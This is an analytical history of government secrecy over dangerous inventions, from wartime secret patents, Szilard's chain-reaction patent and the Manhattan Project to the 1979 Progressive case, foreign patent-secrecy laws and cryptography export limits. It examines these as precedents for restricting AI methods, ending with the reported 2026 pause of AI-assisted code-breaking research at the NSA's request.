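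In some respects secrecy should work better for an AI method than it did for wartime hardware. A rival could buy a new chemical and analyse it, but a finished model reveals little about its training. Gross expects orders to interfere most with inventions that are finished goods and less with hidden manufacturing methods, which training methods resemble. A developer whose order let it keep using the method could still earn money from it and would have less reason to fight the order. Large firms also suffered less in Gross's data. Gross suggests that firms already used to secrecy might even gain from an order that holds back their rivals, and several leading AI companies are already used to secrecy.

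Secrecy is also weaker for AI because a leaked method can be used sooner. A foreign engineer who learned of a synthetic rubber process in 1943 still needed a plant, raw materials and trained workers, so production was years away. An AI laboratory that learns of a training method may already own the computers and data to try it, and might need only weeks.

The wartime programme also covered whole fields at once. At its height, officials made more than half of all radar patent applications secret, so an inventor who couldn't read one probably couldn't find the same information in another. Orders are now far rarer, so an order on a single AI method would leave related research public, and a competent researcher might work out the method from that.

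Most of the wartime secrets also belonged to contractors who were already working under military security. AI researchers change employers, talk to friends at other companies and often publish before anyone files a patent. Many work in the same few cities, and if the result on distance carries over to AI, withholding a patent document would matter least there.

The losses that de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured came from orders lasting more than three years, a very long time in AI. If other laboratories usually find the same method within months, an order would expire or become pointless before it caused losses that large. If they don't, even a one-year delay could give a developer or government valuable time to prepare defences.

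Some proposals would need secrecy to do more than delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that also cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent, warns that continued innovation could dramatically reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. The less computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, the more groups could train one after a leak, and the less protection a measure offers if it discourages only some of them.

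## Secret patents for nuclear weapons and in other countries

### Szilard's chain reaction patent

In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany living in London, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom's nucleus and releases more neutrons that strike further nuclei. Szilard had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he saw that a chain reaction might make such bombs possible. After applying, he asked the government to keep the patent secret, the earliest clear case of someone using a patent to contain a dangerous idea. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he did not want the patent to become public and that assigning it to the government was the only way to prevent this.

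British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret. In September 1935 Szilard explained his ideas to the War Office's research department at Woolwich. The following month the Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), replied that there appeared to be no reason for secrecy as far as the War Office was concerned. The Admiralty took the patent instead, and it remained secret from 1936 until September 1949.

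Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives a different account of Szilard's motives in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. He believes Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British authorities, because a secret military patent would pass before officials who might fund his research. Szilard could have wanted both secrecy and official interest. The patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, according to *New report* (2015), in which MIRI, an AI safety institute, summarises Grace's study of the episode.

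The patent contained little that would have helped a bomb maker. Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, or whether any could. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein works through one of the patent's examples, a reaction that alternates between carbon and beryllium and needs bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed at the time. An early draft pointed to uranium and thorium as the kind of element required, but Szilard removed that passage from the final text. When the British government reviewed the patent, Perrin (1949), an official in its atomic energy division, told Szilard that it would be legally invalid and seemed to depend on isotopes for which there was still no evidence.

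By December 1938 Szilard had given up on the chain reaction and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin had found that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron, a process now called fission. He telegraphed the Admiralty to reinstate the patent. The German chemists did not need Szilard's patent for their discovery, and it did not mention fission.

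Many physicists now saw that a chain reaction might be possible, so Szilard tried to persuade them not to publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, reports that leading American and British physicists agreed but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. In March 1939 Joliot's team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had just found the same thing in separate experiments in New York. MIRI concludes that Joliot's paper led several powers to start weapons programmes, although Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German one. The campaign also gave physicists their first serious system for reviewing papers for security, which Wellerstein considers Szilard's most important contribution here.

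### The Manhattan Project's patents

In May 1939 Joliot's team applied for patents on a nuclear reactor, and later filed in the United States too. By March 1942 the American applications worried Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. A granted patent would publish the idea of a reactor and give foreigners rights over it, and a legal challenge might mean discussing atomic energy in public. As Wellerstein recounts on Restricted Data, the Commissioner of Patents told Bush he could make the applications secret under the wartime law, and Bush had him do so.

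In 1959 a US court rejected the French applications because they did not explain well enough how to build and use a reactor. Wellerstein thinks the patent office would probably have granted them when they were filed if they had concerned any other industry and had not been made secret. Because of the delay, the court judged a 1939 description against working reactors that others had since built.

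In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed officials to control the bomb project through patents as far as possible. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the project, its patent division had recorded about 5,600 inventions in 493 classes by the end of 1946 and approved 2,100 of them for filing. It had filed fewer than 1,800 applications, roughly 1,250 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Canada. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, gives 2,100 as the number filed, but in the official history this is the number approved for filing.

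Almost all of the applications received secrecy orders. The patent office kept the most sensitive ones in separate safes and allowed only the head of an examining division, or one designated assistant, to read certain cases. The project gave only a handful of patent staff access to its "super" secret cases.

Secrecy orders would have hidden these inventions whoever owned them. Officials also wanted to own them because an order does not stop people from using what they already know, and some of the people who knew most about the bomb had their own patent claims. Szilard tried to use his rights in the first reactors to gain more influence over the project. General Leslie Groves, who commanded it, told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed. According to WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, officials also feared that a private inventor or a scientist abroad might patent something first.

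Bush also had a larger aim, which he described in a September 1942 letter to Sir John Anderson, a senior British minister. He wanted government patents to be strong enough to prevent anyone in either country from practising the inventions without a licence. He also expected governments to reach agreements more easily if no private owner had a stake. He acknowledged that governments could add other controls, but thought it would be simpler if they did not have to. IPBiz's *The "patent control policy" of World War II and US 2,852,687* (2009) reproduces the letter from Wellerstein's research.

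Under his plan, the government could enforce its patent rights only after an invention was safe enough to publish, since a secrecy order holds back the patent. This weakness hardly mattered during the war, because the government already controlled the laboratories and factories through contracts and military security.

The patent division used those contracts to acquire the inventions. Many early contracts let the contractor keep an invention and gave the government only a licence. After Roosevelt's directive, the division renegotiated them so that a government officer decided who would own each invention. A contractor received its final payment only after certifying that someone had checked every laboratory notebook for unreported inventions. The division examined more than 6,000 notebooks and managed patent terms in 2,424 contracts.

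Plutonium showed the limits of this method. Glenn Seaborg's team had worked out much of the basic chemistry at the University of California before it had a contract with Bush's office, so the inventors, the university and the government all had a claim. The dispute took about a decade to settle. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb project in 1947, paid each inventor $100,000. Fermi and his colleagues received $300,000 for an earlier patent on producing radioactive substances.

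Some applications stayed secret for decades. Wellerstein found one on a uranium enrichment process that the project filed in September 1945 and the patent office granted in July 2004, after the inventor had died. But secrecy orders worked only if people obeyed them. Klaus Fuchs, one of the three inventors named on a 1944 application for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, was a spy for the Soviet Union.

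People outside the weapons program could also discover the same principles. In 1948 a Scottish inventor who wanted to make impressions on metal plates applied for an American patent on combining fast and slow explosives to shape a blast. Bomb designers had used this principle to compress plutonium, and the US government kept it classified until 1951. The patent office granted the patent in 1952. Wellerstein guesses that officials let the application through because it seemed unrelated to bombs.

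*Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein's main article on the programme, concludes that patents now look inadequate, and perhaps unnecessary, for controlling nuclear weapons. In 1942, however, no other law dealt with the bomb, and Bush knew patents well from battles in the early radio industry. Edward Walterscheid, a former lawyer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was more critical, arguing that ownership of patent rights had "very little to do with protection of national security" (quoted in IPBiz).

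### The Atomic Energy Act

After the war, Congress stopped relying on patents to control the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, barred patents on atomic weapons and restricted information about them directly.

The current patent rules begin at section 2181 of Title 42 of the US Code, under *Patents and Inventions*. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful solely in an atomic weapon. An invention with other uses can receive a patent, but the owner has no rights over its use in a weapon. Congress also revoked existing patents on weapons-only inventions and promised their owners compensation.

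The ban on patenting atomic weapons affects how inventors describe their work. In 1967 the patent office granted a patent on a pressure switch for "airborne ordnance devices". Wellerstein identified it from its drawings as the switch used in the first atomic bombs. The application described the switch as suitable for any kind of bomb, because a patent limited to atomic bombs would have been unlawful. Anyone who recognised the drawings could learn something about how those weapons worked.

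A ban on patents also removes the usual reason for telling the government about an invention. The act therefore requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy to report it within 180 days of realising this, unless they describe it in a patent application by then. The US Code requires officials to keep the reports confidential, and inventors who comply can apply for a financial award even if they cannot get a patent. A similar AI law would cover methods that a laboratory never planned to patent, which secrecy orders miss, but it would still depend on the laboratory recognising that a method was dangerous and reporting it.

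The act's strongest disclosure control is the born secret rule. It applies to "Restricted Data", which means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls this a "new and sweeping category". The data are restricted without any official having to classify them, even if they come from outside the government, and they remain restricted until the government declassifies them. The lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government could therefore seek to stop a publication without showing that anyone had leaked or stolen the information in it.

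### The Progressive case

The best-known test of this rule began in early 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland said his information was already public. The government replied that some of it had never been published, and that even public facts could become dangerous when selected and combined.

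In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) found concepts in the article that were vital to the hydrogen bomb and that he could not find in the public record. He relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who stated that the public literature did not reveal the design in Morland's manuscript. The defence had used one of Bethe's own published articles as a source.

Warren doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that would take a large, sophisticated industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American explosion, so even a delay seemed valuable to him. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but if he wrongly allowed it, he might help cause a nuclear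 war. In late March he issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history.

The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and that publication would help them debate nuclear policy. Warren saw no reason the public needed technical details for that debate. But Warren's reasoning mattered less than whether the information would stay secret while the case continued.

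The injunction did not last long. In a later opinion in the same case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin recorded the defendants' claim that the article's three main concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public, but refused to lift the injunction. Meanwhile, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

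In September Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the bomb's main principles in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it. The press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* recorded that the government moved to drop its case the next day. Because there was no longer a secret to protect, the appeals court then cancelled the injunction without deciding whether it had been lawful. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

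The case therefore left the born secret rule in force, but no appeals court approved its use against someone who had assembled a secret from public sources. Parker writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for classification decisions, although other courts need not follow a trial judge's opinion. The injunction kept Morland's article out of print for about six months, but it also drew much attention to the secret, and other people worked it out and published it while the magazine obeyed the court.

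### Why the nuclear model was workable

Since the hydrogen bomb's design was published in 1979, only India and North Korea have announced a first test of one, and experts dispute India's. This suggests that design secrecy was not the main barrier, but it is weak evidence because many countries never wanted the weapon or had promised not to build it. It fits the argument in *Open-Source Nukes* (Muth, 2025) that the main safeguard is the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb. Muth describes this as a minority view.

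Warren's fear that publication would help a determined country is compatible with Muth's view. Knowing the design can save time for a government that already has the fissile material and the industry, but it is almost useless to a group that has neither. Producing fissile material takes large plants, and governments can guard those plants, measure their output and watch for unexplained losses. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) accordingly set up a programme for government control of the production, ownership and use of the material, as well as controls on information.

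Bush had come to doubt that scientific secrecy could protect the bomb. In a September 1945 memorandum to President Truman, which Grace reproduces, he wrote that the secret lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. He argued that the United States could not hide the science from the Soviet Union without also hiding it from most American scientists. He recommended international collaboration because he feared a secret arms race.

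The government also paid for most early nuclear weapons research and was the only lawful buyer of the results, so it could write secrecy and ownership into contracts before anyone invented anything. Researchers who refused its terms had few other places to work. Private companies, by contrast, fund most AI research and sell the results to the public. Nuclear law could also define the dangerous field by a few physical materials. Dangerous AI methods would be much harder to define, because the same training technique might improve both a translation tool and a system that designs weapons. The closest equivalent to fissile material may be the advanced chips used for training, which are scarce and easier to count than ideas, but companies already own many of them and use them for ordinary business.

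### Secret patents in other countries

Many countries can make a patent application secret without a law specific to the technology. None of the patent laws in the table lists AI as a field subject to secrecy, but most use tests broad enough to cover an AI method with military value.

| Country | Who decides | What can become secret | Nearest provision to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The patent office imposes secrecy and a government minister reviews it | Information that might harm national security or public safety | None by name; ministers can notify the office of new kinds of sensitive information |
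| Germany | The patent office, after hearing the Defence Ministry | State secrets, as the criminal code defines them | None by name; the law has no list of technologies |
| France | The Defence Ministry reviews applications and can request continued secrecy | Any invention in a patent application | None by name; the law has no list of technologies |
| Japan | The patent office screens applications and the Cabinet Office reviews them | Inventions in 25 listed fields that could endanger the state or the public | Autonomous control technology connected with weapons |
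| China | The patent office, with a separate defence patent office for military inventions | Inventions that involve national security or other major national interests | None by name; the law has no list of technologies |

In Britain, secrecy no longer depends on a request from an inventor like Szilard. Section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office block publication, including on grounds of public safety. The minister must review the decision within nine months of filing and at least once a year afterwards. American law has no public safety test, which could matter for AI because a method might help criminals cause serious harm without threatening the armed forces.

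Section 23 requires British residents to get permission before filing abroad, or to file in Britain first and wait six weeks, if the application concerns military technology or information that might harm national security or public safety. The British patent office publishes a list of technologies to help applicants judge whether the rule affects them, whereas the American government keeps its current screening list secret. If secrecy causes hardship to someone whose application is otherwise ready for grant, the minister may pay compensation but does not have to.

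Germany can grant a patent and keep it secret, whereas an American inventor must wait for declassification to receive one. The German patent office enters secret patents in a special register that the public cannot read. An applicant who hears nothing within four months of filing can usually assume the invention does not need secrecy. Inventors can claim compensation for losses they could not reasonably be expected to bear. Anyone who files a state secret abroad without official consent faces up to five years in prison, compared with two years in the United States.

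In France, a patent applicant may not disclose or freely exploit the invention until the authorities give permission, which comes automatically after five months unless the government extends the ban. The government can extend it for a year at a time but must compensate the owner for the harm, and a court sets the amount if the two sides disagree. A French order on an AI training method could therefore stop its inventor from using the method, whereas the mildest American order lets a company keep using its invention.

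Japan had no comparable system until May 2024, when the patent provisions of its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 took effect. The patent office has three months to refer an application that falls within one of the listed fields to the Cabinet Office, which weighs the danger of publication against the harm that secrecy would do to industry and consults other ministries and outside experts. For ten of the fields, which have substantial civilian uses, the rules also require a connection with defence or government funding.

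In Japan, an applicant can withdraw a patent application only before a secrecy designation takes effect. After that, the applicant must keep the invention secret and needs permission to use it. The government compensates the applicant for losses that would normally follow from these restrictions. Each designation lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Japan's published list of 25 fields gives inventors more certainty than a general test would, but it would not cover a general method for training AI models unless the method formed part of something on the list, such as a guided weapon.

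China has a separate class of defence patents, which its defence patent office examines in secret. The ordinary patent office handles secret inventions that affect other national interests. Anyone who wants to file abroad for a patent on an invention made in China must first request a confidentiality review, whatever the subject or the inventor's nationality. An applicant who skips the review cannot obtain a Chinese patent on the invention. The review lets the government see AI methods before companies file to patent them abroad, but not methods that companies keep as trade secrets.

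NATO members can also protect one another's secret applications under an agreement they signed in Paris in September 1960. If the government of the inventor's country has imposed secrecy and authorised a filing in another member country, the second country must keep the application secret too. Its government may require the applicant to give up any claim against it for losses caused by the secrecy. The agreement does not list specific technologies, so it would cover an AI method with a defence use if the first government had made it secret.

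## Government limits on cryptography research, from 1977 to 2026

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a closer precedent for AI methods than nuclear weapons are, because a cipher needs only mathematics and a computer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, had little competition from outside researchers for most of its history. Landau explains in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that computers changed this. Banks and other businesses needed to send data securely, and universities began to publish research on how.

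### The 1977 warning

The most important new result was public-key cryptography, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can decrypt. The first working system was RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, then publishes *n* and an exponent. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, raises that number to the published exponent and sends the remainder after dividing by *n*. The recipient uses the primes to compute a second exponent that reverses the process.

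With the primes 3 and 11, for example, *n* is 33, and the exponents 3 and 7 work. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the recipient computes 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The system is secure only if nobody else can recover the primes from *n*, which researchers expected to be impractical for large enough numbers. A competent programmer could write a working version from a description not much longer than this one.

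In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium with several papers on the new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned in a letter that presenting them might expose the institute and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which treats cryptography with defence uses as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency denied trying to suppress the research and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own.

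Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, was among the researchers due to present. His group presented after Stanford's lawyers had considered the matter, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure their universities would stand behind them, and the government took no action.

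Diffie and Landau (2002) describe the government's response to this research as an attempt to gain the same "born classified" control over cryptography that the Energy Department claimed over atomic energy. Justice Department lawyers considered the comparison in a May 1978 memorandum, which the House Committee on Government Operations later made public. They called the atomic energy controls perhaps the closest analogy, but found no case in which anyone had tested those controls against the right to free speech. They were also unsure whether the government would have to pay for ideas it took over, since a cryptographic algorithm did not appear to be patentable.

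### The secrecy orders of 1978 and 1987

No "born secret" rule for cryptography ever became law, but the NSA could already request a secrecy order on any cryptographic invention submitted to the patent office. Three such orders led to public disputes.

| Invention | Patent application | Secrecy order | Agency behind it | Order lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Davida's cipher device | October 1977 | 21 April 1978 | NSA | June 1978, after about eight weeks |
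| Voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller | 20 October 1977 | About 21 April 1978 | NSA | 11 October 1978, after nearly six months |
| Identification scheme by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir | 9 July 1986 | 6 January 1987 | Army | Early 1987, within two days of researchers' calls to the NSA |

Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed his device to protect computers from intruders. In a comment on security expert Schneier's blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), a reader identifies the device as a key-stream generator that later received a US patent. Such a generator produces a long sequence of bits, which the sender combines with a message to scramble it.

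The order went to Davida, to one of his graduate students, and to the foundation that handled the university's patents. Bremer (1978) attached a copy to *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*. The order required the recipients to warn any American they had already told about the invention. If they had told a foreigner, they had to give that person's name and address to the commissioner and keep quiet about the order.

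A university could hardly comply with these terms. Davida told Congress that he first heard of the order by telephone, as students who were waiting to see him listened. The department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and Davida had put some of the material in a funding proposal. He worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of a leak.

The university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research, for help. A Milwaukee newspaper then broke the story and *The New York Times* picked it up. Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, wrote that the foundation had not used the formal petition process and that the university administration's efforts had apparently got the order lifted. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later testified that a middle-level employee had tried to hold a line that researchers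 "had clearly already … passed".

Nicolai's group wanted to sell a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. It used spread-spectrum technology, which spreads a signal over a wide range of frequencies. The NSA's declassified internal history, quoted in the comment on Schneier's post, describes a disagreement within the agency over whether to impose a secrecy order. The research staff and the staff who protected American communications opposed one, and one senior official argued that it was too late because so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems existed. The staff who intercepted foreign communications wanted an order, and Inman sided with them, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

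Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of planning to limit Americans' privacy. Inman complained to Congress that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicist on the same day, and that the dispute had helped to market the scrambler. The government lifted the order nine days before the inventors' deadline to file abroad and keep their original filing date. They received a US patent in February 1980.

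The 1987 order concerned a way for people to prove that they know a secret number without revealing it, which is useful for identity cards and passwords. In its simplest form, a cardholder has a secret number *s* and publishes a number *v* such that *v* × *s*² leaves a remainder of 1 after division by a large public number *n*. The check then runs in rounds, with all arithmetic using remainders after division by *n*:

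1. The cardholder picks a random number *r* and sends *r*².
2. The checker asks for either *r* or *r* × *s*, choosing at random.
3. If the answer is *r*, the checker squares it. If the answer is *r* × *s*, the checker squares it and multiplies by *v*, which cancels out *s*². Either way, the result should match the number from the first step.

An impostor who does not know *s* can prepare for only one of the two questions, so each round catches the impostor half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million. The real cardholder passes every time, and someone who watches the exchange learns nothing that would help them impersonate the cardholder later. Landau reports that the full scheme, which uses several secret numbers, was about a hundred times faster than schemes based on RSA.

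The inventors were Israelis who had done the work at the Weizmann Institute in Israel with Israeli money. By the time of the order, they had spoken about it at universities in three parts of the world and at two large conferences in California. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, and Shamir had to tell its organisers to destroy their copies. *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* (Outerbridge, 1987), a post to an internet discussion group, reproduces an Associated Press report in which Shamir described his surprise at receiving a letter that threatened him with two years in prison. The Weizmann Institute had already mailed Outerbridge a summary of the research the previous August.

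The application mentioned potential military uses, so the patent office had to send it to the defence agencies. The Defense Department later said that the Army would not have asked for an order if its reviewers had known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the government rescinded the order within two days. Shamir did not receive official notice for another month and a half. He gave his talk in May to about 300 people and thanked the NSA for its help behind the scenes.

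In each case, the order came too late or the government could not defend it in public. But these orders are known because the inventors protested, so they may not be typical. The NSA was also responsible for the secrecy of three of the four pre-war patent applications still secret in 1980. Orders probably worked better on inventors who already accepted military secrecy than on academics and small companies.

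### Publishing before filing

NSA director Inman said that if Davida had published in academic journals instead of applying for a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Nestor, who dates the remark to 1979, uses it to show how easily an inventor can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act.

Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 made this even easier. An American applicant can now publish, use or sell an invention anywhere in the world and still file within a year. Publishing early may help, because a rival's later independent publication then does not count against the application. Because China and much of Europe are stricter about early publication, a company that plans to sell abroad is more likely to receive a secrecy order than someone who posts a dangerous method online.

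Some people suggested that Davida had put profit ahead of academic freedom by applying for a patent. He replied that most of the income would go to the university, which could use it to pay for research and depend less on government money.

### Voluntary review

The NSA had better reasons for concern than these cases suggest, and Wallerstein lists several. Published research might give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the ones they already used, or help them attack American codes. Some military equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, so a new result could endanger machines that the government could not quickly replace. But American businesses needed strong encryption to protect them against fraud and sabotage, and too much secrecy could leave them exposed.

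The NSA first tried to influence research through its funding. From 1977 the NSF sent it cryptography proposals for comment, but kept the right to fund them anyway. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss NSA funding instead. The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December with a new condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on different terms.

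Inman also warned researchers that the agency might ask Congress for new powers if the two sides could not agree. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member group of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered and rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers. It had no access to classified information, so it could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

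Under the system it proposed in 1981, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

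Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the proposal. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. He also thought electronic spying on private companies was a greater danger to the country than open research.

The NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982. It objected to two, and in both cases reached an agreement with the authors. By January 1988, according to Landau, the total had passed 500, and the agency said it had asked for changes in "a small number". An NSA request led at least one researcher not to publish. Some computer scientists still thought the system discouraged research, but relations with the agency were much calmer than in the 1970s. Landau suggests that the agency helped Shamir partly to keep relations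 calm, since it could follow outside research more easily if researchers sent in their papers.

These figures show that researchers cooperated, but not whether the review protected any secrets. The NSA was not fully satisfied because it feared that an author would send a major breakthrough to a journal and to the agency at the same time, and that the paper would spread before anyone at the agency understood it.

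The system also depended on unusual conditions. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge each paper, and few papers caused a problem. AI research is far larger, and no government agency has a comparable lead in expertise over the companies that do it.

### The export limits of the 1990s

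Export law gave the government more power than secrecy orders did because it also covered software and technical information that nobody had tried to patent. For much of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, and could generally sell ordinary foreign customers only products with short keys. A key is the secret number needed to read a message, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A typical limit of 40 bits allowed about 1.1 trillion keys, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all.

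The mathematics was already public, so programmers in other countries could write strong encryption themselves. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal officials investigated for about three years and closed the case without charges. Printed books did not need an export licence, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it to produce a working copy.

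In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt communications but let government agencies hold a copy of the keys. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts that companies and security researchers opposed the chip and that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in its design. The administration eventually dropped the proposal.

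By the late 1990s even the NSA supported looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Companies and researchers had challenged the rules in Congress and in the courts, partly on free speech grounds, and in 2000 the government removed most of the limits on commercial products. While they lasted, the rules led many foreign customers to use American software with weak encryption. But anyone who knew the encryption was weak and looked for something better could find it for free.

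### The pause in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to make the kind of discovery that the NSA had feared in 1982. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that several companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms at risk.

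Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement. In Castro's summary, the companies said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in existing systems with the help of unreleased AI models, and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies have not published their methods. They also restricted customers' ability to search for weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

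Some of the research had already stopped by then. On 6 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (the story also appeared in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). Reuters said Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google's work had almost stopped in November. Its report relied on two anonymous sources, only one of whom gave the date for Anthropic, and neither company responded to questions. *The New York Times* separately reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Axios reported that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

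The NSA is now considering stricter rules and has shared its proposals with the companies. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. The agency may also limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its own sensitive projects, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

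None of these reports mentions a secrecy order or a patent application. The government could have issued an order without announcing it, but only on a patent application, and a company that finds a weakness in a widely used cipher has little reason to file one. The NSA therefore seems to have used a request to get something it had no power to order under the Invention Secrecy Act. Requests can work when only a few companies have the strongest models and all of them want good relations with the government. But they don't bind other developers, and a company that agrees to a request can later stop cooperating.

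### The dispute over the NSA's proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that officials were right to decide how companies carry it out and who sees the results. He also called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, so his view may not extend to other dangerous AI research.

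Secrecy has a clear benefit while people are still replacing vulnerable systems. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone publishes a practical attack, no upgrade can protect messages that an adversary has already copied, although some will lose value over time. A company's unpublished results would also be an obvious target for spies from China and elsewhere. Security clearances would let the government vet the people who handle those results, but clearances would not protect a badly secured computer.

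Critics doubt that the United States can keep the knowledge to itself. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, a pause that began in October could end Anthropic's lead by the end of January. The companies' best unreleased models may give them a longer lead, but OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other capable laboratories could find them too.

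A clearance rule might also drive away some of the people who do this work. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who might have to stop working even on their own results. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's researchers were already very frustrated by the pause.

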